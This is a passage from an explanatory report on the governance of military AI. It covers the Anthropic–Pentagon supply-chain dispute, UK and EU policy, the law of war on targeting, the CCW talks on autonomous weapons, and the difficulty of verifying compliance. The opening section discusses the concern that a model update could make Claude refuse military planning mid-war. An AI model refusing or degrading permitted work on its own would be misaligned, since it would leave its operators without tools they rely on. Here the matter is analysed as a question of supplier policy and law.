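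The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, arguing that the company's ability to influence its own models endangered national security. Unlike a rifle maker, which cannot stop its rifles from firing after delivery, a company that trains a language model influences which requests the model refuses and may also supply new versions. If an update during a war made Claude refuse to help plan attacks, officers could lose a tool they relied on.

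This danger is real, but it isn't unique to Anthropic. Any company that updates military software could degrade it, even one that has announced no limits on its use. Contracts could reduce the danger. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Trump's June memorandum requires contracts to bar suppliers from disabling or degrading essential systems without federal approval. The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policy.

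Courts have ruled differently on two parallel designations, which rest on different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the government's security argument. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

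Both cases concern how the government may treat a supplier, so they do not settle whether any use of AI in war is safe or lawful. They also suggest that suppliers have limited power to set conditions. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms, but it could not stop the Pentagon from hiring its competitors, and other companies have now seen that refusing can harm a company.

Even if Anthropic had got its way, its conditions would have been a poor substitute for law. They would have covered only its own models, and its managers could have dropped them later. A supplier may also be unable to see how a customer uses its product, as Microsoft admitted was the case with its products on Israel's own servers. A law can bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it uses. Horowitz thinks Congress could make a difference by passing legislation that keeps people at the centre of decisions to use force. CSIS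 has a different objection to private power, arguing that the military should own the software that coordinates its drones so that a chief executive cannot take it away.

However, a supplier can act before Congress does, and its public refusal can draw attention to a gap in the law. Gizmodo describes Democratic bills that followed the dispute, including one from Senator Adam Schiff that would give a human commander the final say over autonomous weapons and protect whistleblowers. This influence on Congress may matter more than any term Anthropic could have put in its contract.

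### Britain and the European Union

Britain also relies mainly on policy rather than a dedicated law. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This is about as flexible as the American wording. But the ministry's 2024 rulebook, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, covers military AI generally, so it also applies to targeting software that is not itself a weapon. The legal and policy advisers involved in British targeting could also object to a strike that software recommended.

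Britain's plans for autonomous targeting have raised concerns about human control and civilian casualties, Overton (2026) reports in *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence. Overton also criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, it would be hard to tell whether new software was killing more civilians than the methods it replaced.

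Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells software for screening job applicants will have to meet the Act's requirements for risk management and human oversight, but one that sells software only for recognising tanks will not. If the company also sells the tank-recognition software to a civilian buyer, the Act can apply to the civilian use.

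The AI Act's military exclusion reflects the EU's treaties, which leave national security to member states. Armies must still follow the laws of war and national rules. But the quality of the checks depends on each country, and a government that buys a foreign targeting system cannot assume that the AI Act required the supplier to test it.

### Has talk of a race lowered safety standards?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that talk of an AI arms race is lowering safety standards for military systems. They compare AI with nuclear power. During the Cold War, the engineer Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped develop ways to measure the risks of nuclear technology. He proposed that nuclear power should expose people to an annual risk of death of no more than about 1 in 10,000, similar to risks they already accepted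 in daily life. He thought that in a democracy, experts should measure such risks but let the public and its representatives decide which ones to accept.

Khlaaf and Myers West say that governments have not set comparable limits for AI, so AI companies and some safety organisations have set their own. They accuse these groups of weakening the meaning of established terms such as "safety case", which can make a system sound as if it has passed a much stricter test than it has. They also expect poor standards to weaken the United States, because its enemies can exploit the faults in unreliable AI. Their argument about who should set limits also applies to Anthropic's conditions, since a company set those too.

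Some evidence supports their claim. In his January strategy, Hegseth ranked the risk of moving slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment and did not mention ethics, and the Pentagon wants to cut its testing office. But Directive 3000.09 never set a numerical limit on wrong attacks, and its 2023 testing rules are demanding on paper. The public record is therefore better evidence of pressure to lower standards than of how far they have fallen.

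Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a safety standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Suppose analysts misidentify 4% of targets in any weather. Software misidentifies 1% in clear weather and 30% in fog, and one operation in 20 takes place in fog. The software's average error rate is about 2.5%, lower than the analysts', but an operation in fog could be a disaster. Commanders still need to compare software with people, because people would otherwise do the work, but they should do so separately for each set of conditions.

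The main reply is that delay also leads to deaths. The American government argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting could hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Autonomous machines can also keep soldiers out of danger. After an American F-15E was shot down over Iran in April 2026, rescuing its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people. Bondar and Mande argue that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is learning from autonomous weapons it already uses in Ukraine.

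Whether testing is worth the delay depends partly on what testers might find. Suppose a new system would save ten lives a month in a war, and proper testing would take six months. The delay would lead to 60 more deaths. If there is a 20% chance that the system has a fault that would kill 500 people, and testing would reveal it, testing saves 100 lives on average. If the chance is only 10%, testing saves 50 lives, fewer than are lost to the delay. Officials may not know which figure is closer until they have done some testing.

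In peacetime, the same six-month delay would lead to few deaths or none. Bondar and Mande want American forces to start experimenting with autonomy now, in training exercises. This would give testers time to find faults before a war, when every month of delay would lead to more deaths.

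## What international rules limit military AI?

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies to every attack, whatever weapon or software an army uses. The Pentagon can't rewrite this law by itself, as it can its directive on autonomous weapons. Governments agree that the law covers autonomous weapons, but binding international standards written specifically for them barely exist, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Diplomats have discussed such standards since 2014, and in November 2026 they extended the talks by two years.

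### What the law requires of any attack

Much of the law on choosing targets comes down to the rules in this table.

| Rule | When software recommends a target | When an autonomous weapon searches for one |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction: attack only fighters and military objectives | The officer must judge whether the target is military, and the software's label is only evidence | The commander must have good reason to think the weapon can tell military from civilian objects in that place |
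| Proportionality: do not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage | The officer weighs the harm from one known strike | The commander weighs the harm in advance, for every place the weapon might strike |
| Precautions: do everything feasible to check the target and reduce harm, and stop if the target turns out to be civilian | The officer looks for other evidence before approving | The commander limits the area, the time and the types of target, and keeps a way to stop the weapon where feasible |

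Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extended the Geneva Conventions, sets out these rules in detail. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined it. Customary law, which develops from practices that states consistently follow and accept as binding, still applies to them, but states disagree about some of its details.

These duties fall on people, so an officer can't hand them over to software. Someone who approves a name from a list like Lavender's has to judge whether the man is a fighter, and a 20-second check that he is male is almost no help. The law requires every feasible check, though it sets no minimum probability that a target is military. Fast software arguably makes this duty stricter. If Maven saves planners several hours, they could spend one of them looking at recent images, so they would find it harder to argue that they had no time.

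With an autonomous weapon, the commander has to judge proportionality before knowing what the weapon will hit. Suppose a drone searches an area for a tank. There is a 90% chance that it will find one in open fields, where the explosion would harm no civilians, and a 10% chance in a village, where the explosion would kill 20. The average is two civilian deaths, which a commander might accept for a tank. But a pilot who saw the tank in the village might consider 20 deaths excessive and call off the attack. The drone would attack anyway, unless it could recognise the civilians and was programmed to stop. A careful commander would therefore leave the village out of the search area.

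### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or harm civilians indiscriminately. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines and incendiary weapons, and they bind the states that accept them. Supporters of new rules want to add a protocol on autonomous weapons, but the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block it.

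When the talks began in 2014, AI-guided weapons were still largely science fiction, according to Fortune (2021). In 2019 the members endorsed a set of guiding principles, including that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". The principles were a political commitment and created no new law. At the time, campaigners counted 30 states that explicitly supported a ban by treaty, the Arms Control Association reported.

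The convention's 2021 review conference ended without a decision to negotiate. Russia, India and the United States were among the countries that doubted a treaty was needed, according to Cyprus Mail's *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021). A campaigner predicted at the time that countries such as Austria and New Zealand would start negotiations elsewhere. Five years later, both countries were still seeking a protocol within the convention.

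In 2023 the CCW's members gave a group of government experts three years to agree on the "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. Under the group's December 2025 draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), states would not make, buy or transfer autonomous weapons that could not comply with the law of war. They could keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures.

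The experts adopted their final report by consensus in September 2026, after a last round of cuts. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening it. The final version omits references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The commander with the searching drone would need predictability most. The report still covers it in part, since according to the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, the text requires that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects.

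IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the two countries also removed a requirement for a person to review AI-selected targets. The Post relied on documents and three people who knew about the closed talks. InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026) adds that American and Russian officials proposed changes for about 15 hours. Each of their delegations had around ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as others, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up.

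The report contains a working definition of autonomous weapons. In den Bosch explained in a United Nations transcript that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A Patriot battery with an auto-fire mode would therefore probably count, even if its makers meant the crew to fire it by hand. He also said that if officers identify a particular scattered tank formation themselves, they have chosen a specific group of targets. If they tell the weapon to attack tanks and it decides which ones, it counts as autonomous.

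### The November 2026 conference

Human Rights Watch reports that 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules by September. Of these, 70 were members of the convention, or about 55% of its membership. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) gives 98 for November, but this includes states that were only open to negotiating.

Early in the five-day conference, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that by Thursday evening delegates had put brackets around the proposal's main parts to mark disagreement. On Friday, he writes, the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to define, and later an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements.

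At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, under the draft text, states would still negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding.

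This is a small step forward at best, although the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference called it "significant". The experts were previously asked to formulate the elements of an instrument and are now asked to elaborate an instrument, but they still need consensus, and the instrument's legal status is still open. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Before the conference, Austria had warned that another mandate for discussion would not settle the remaining disagreements.

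The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law was enough. According to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia had told a preparatory meeting in September that each state should choose its own methods of human control. At the same meeting, China supported developing rules within the convention but asked only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate, a phrase vague enough to fit almost any outcome.

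### Votes, declarations and summits

A protocol would legally bind the states that joined it. Most other international statements on military AI are political promises, which a government can break without violating the law, though it may lose trust.

The UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons belong to this group. The Assembly adopted the first in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and another a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United States voted for both but against a third in 2025. In October 2026, 163 states supported a further resolution, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups.

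No state has a veto in the Assembly, so its members could start treaty negotiations despite Russian and American objections. They did this for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons could also fail to attract the states that have them, though it might still make such weapons less acceptable and discourage companies in the states that join from building them.

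The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Governments that endorse it promise, among other things, to test their systems, train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. More than 50 had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The declaration covers military AI in general, including software such as Maven, which the Geneva talks mostly leave out.

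A series of summits called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) has a similarly wide scope. The Netherlands and South Korea convened the first in The Hague in February 2023, and the ICRC saw it as a sign of interest in political action. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action". China attended but did not endorse it. The United Nations has since added its own forum on military uses of AI, according to *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026).

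### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have also discussed AI directly. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, Axios reported. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

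Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). An earlier understanding was narrower but was recorded in writing. In November 2024, the White House's account of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi said both had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

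Even if both governments stand by Bessent's version, the word "involved" is vague. An officer who launches a drone to search for tanks is involved in the attack, and so is one who approves 1,000 recommendations in a day. The incident channel may be more useful in the near term. If a Chinese drone attacked an American ship because of a software fault, China could use the channel to explain this before the United States responded, though American officials would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

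### Why compliance is hard to check

Suppose a treaty requires a person to approve every target. An inspector examines a drone on Monday and finds that it waits for approval. On Tuesday the army removes the wait with a software update, and the drone looks the same. Inspecting more drones does not solve this, because the army can update them all after the inspectors leave.

Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short code calculated from the whole program that almost certainly changes if anyone alters it. A different fingerprint at the next visit would reveal an update. But armies at war constantly update their software for legitimate reasons, such as recognising vehicles in snow. Someone would have to examine every new version, and it is hard to tell from a neural network's weights what it will attack.

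States are also reluctant to give anyone access to their software. Turkey said in September that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data. Secrecy protects industry, and it also keeps an enemy from testing camouflage against the software.

Hardware is easier to check. A treaty could require a working radio link to an operator, which the V2U apparently lacked, and an inspector could open the drone to confirm it has one. But a drone with a radio can still choose its own targets. Wreckage can reveal more, as it did in Zaporizhzhia, but an army that wanted to hide what its drones can do would encrypt their software.

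Export bans can conflict with civilian uses of the same technology. The small commercial computers in Russia's drones could also guide farm robots, so a ban broad enough to keep them from every arms maker would also keep them from farmers. Software can also cross a border without passing through customs. Governments can more easily control finished weapons and specialised military parts, although Russia's volunteers built their first Molniya drones largely without either.

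### An earlier ban that worked and a rule that failed

CCW members have already banned one type of weapon before armies widely adopted it. In 1995 they agreed on a protocol against laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. The United States, Russia and China have joined it, and blinding lasers have not become a common weapon. Armies gave up little, since they had other ways to stop enemy soldiers and could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs.

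The submarine rules adopted between the world wars were less successful. Under a 1936 protocol, a submarine generally could not sink a merchant ship until it had put the passengers and crew somewhere safe. To do this it had to surface, which gave up its main advantage and exposed it to any guns on the ship. Germany, Britain and the United States all accepted the rule, but Germany abandoned it within months of the start of the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

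Where jamming cuts the radio link, a rule that a person must approve every drone strike would resemble the submarine rule, because an army that obeyed it would lose many of its attacks. The best candidates for a lasting ban are weapons that armies can do without. Armies may no longer be able to do without drones that hunt individual soldiers, which is an argument for agreeing on limits before more armies depend on these drones.

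The wording of the laser ban also helped, because it covers weapons designed for a particular purpose and so didn't affect civilian lasers and rangefinders. The experts' report instead defines weapons by their capability. A government would find this definition harder to evade by claiming an innocent purpose, but it also covers more weapons that armies want to keep.

### A ban, limits or existing law

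The case for a complete ban on autonomous weapons is mainly moral. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called them "morally repugnant", according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). Carolyne Mélanie Régimbal, a UN disarmament official, says the decision to take a human life must always remain with a person. On this view, greater accuracy would not make the weapons acceptable. But a complete ban would also cover systems that defend ships from missiles arriving too fast for people to respond, and few navies would give those up.

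The UN and the ICRC have jointly proposed a narrower rule, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects the user can't predict. In a paper for the experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) also recommended limiting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. A tank is military by nature. A house is not, though it can become a military objective if, for example, soldiers store ammunition in it. A camera can often recognise a tank, but it can't see what is inside a house. Under this limit, an autonomous drone could not legally hunt for propane tanks near a petrol station, but a ship's autonomous defences could still shoot down missiles.

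Russia and the United States argue that existing law is sufficient. It already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon. The American government has long pointed to the precision that autonomous weapons might offer, and Russia says they could reduce harm. Turkey, which also opposes a binding instrument, wants the word "must" in the experts' report to refer only to each state's existing obligations. New rules could also become outdated, or bind careful armies while others ignored them.

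Existing law leaves a lot to interpretation, which weakens this position. One army might let a commander send a drone to search a city for an hour, while another might allow only ten minutes over open country, and both could say they had taken every feasible precaution. Austria warns that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. The ICRC's limits would settle some of these disputes with only a modest loss of military capability, which makes them the most promising of the three options. However, inspectors would struggle to confirm that a drone able to recognise vehicles had no setting for people.

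None of the options does much about software that recommends targets to a person. The law of war already protected the school in Minab, and the missiles that hit it were not known to choose their own targets. Even the human review that the United States and Russia reportedly removed from the experts' report might not have saved the school, because earlier reviews of the building had missed the mistake.
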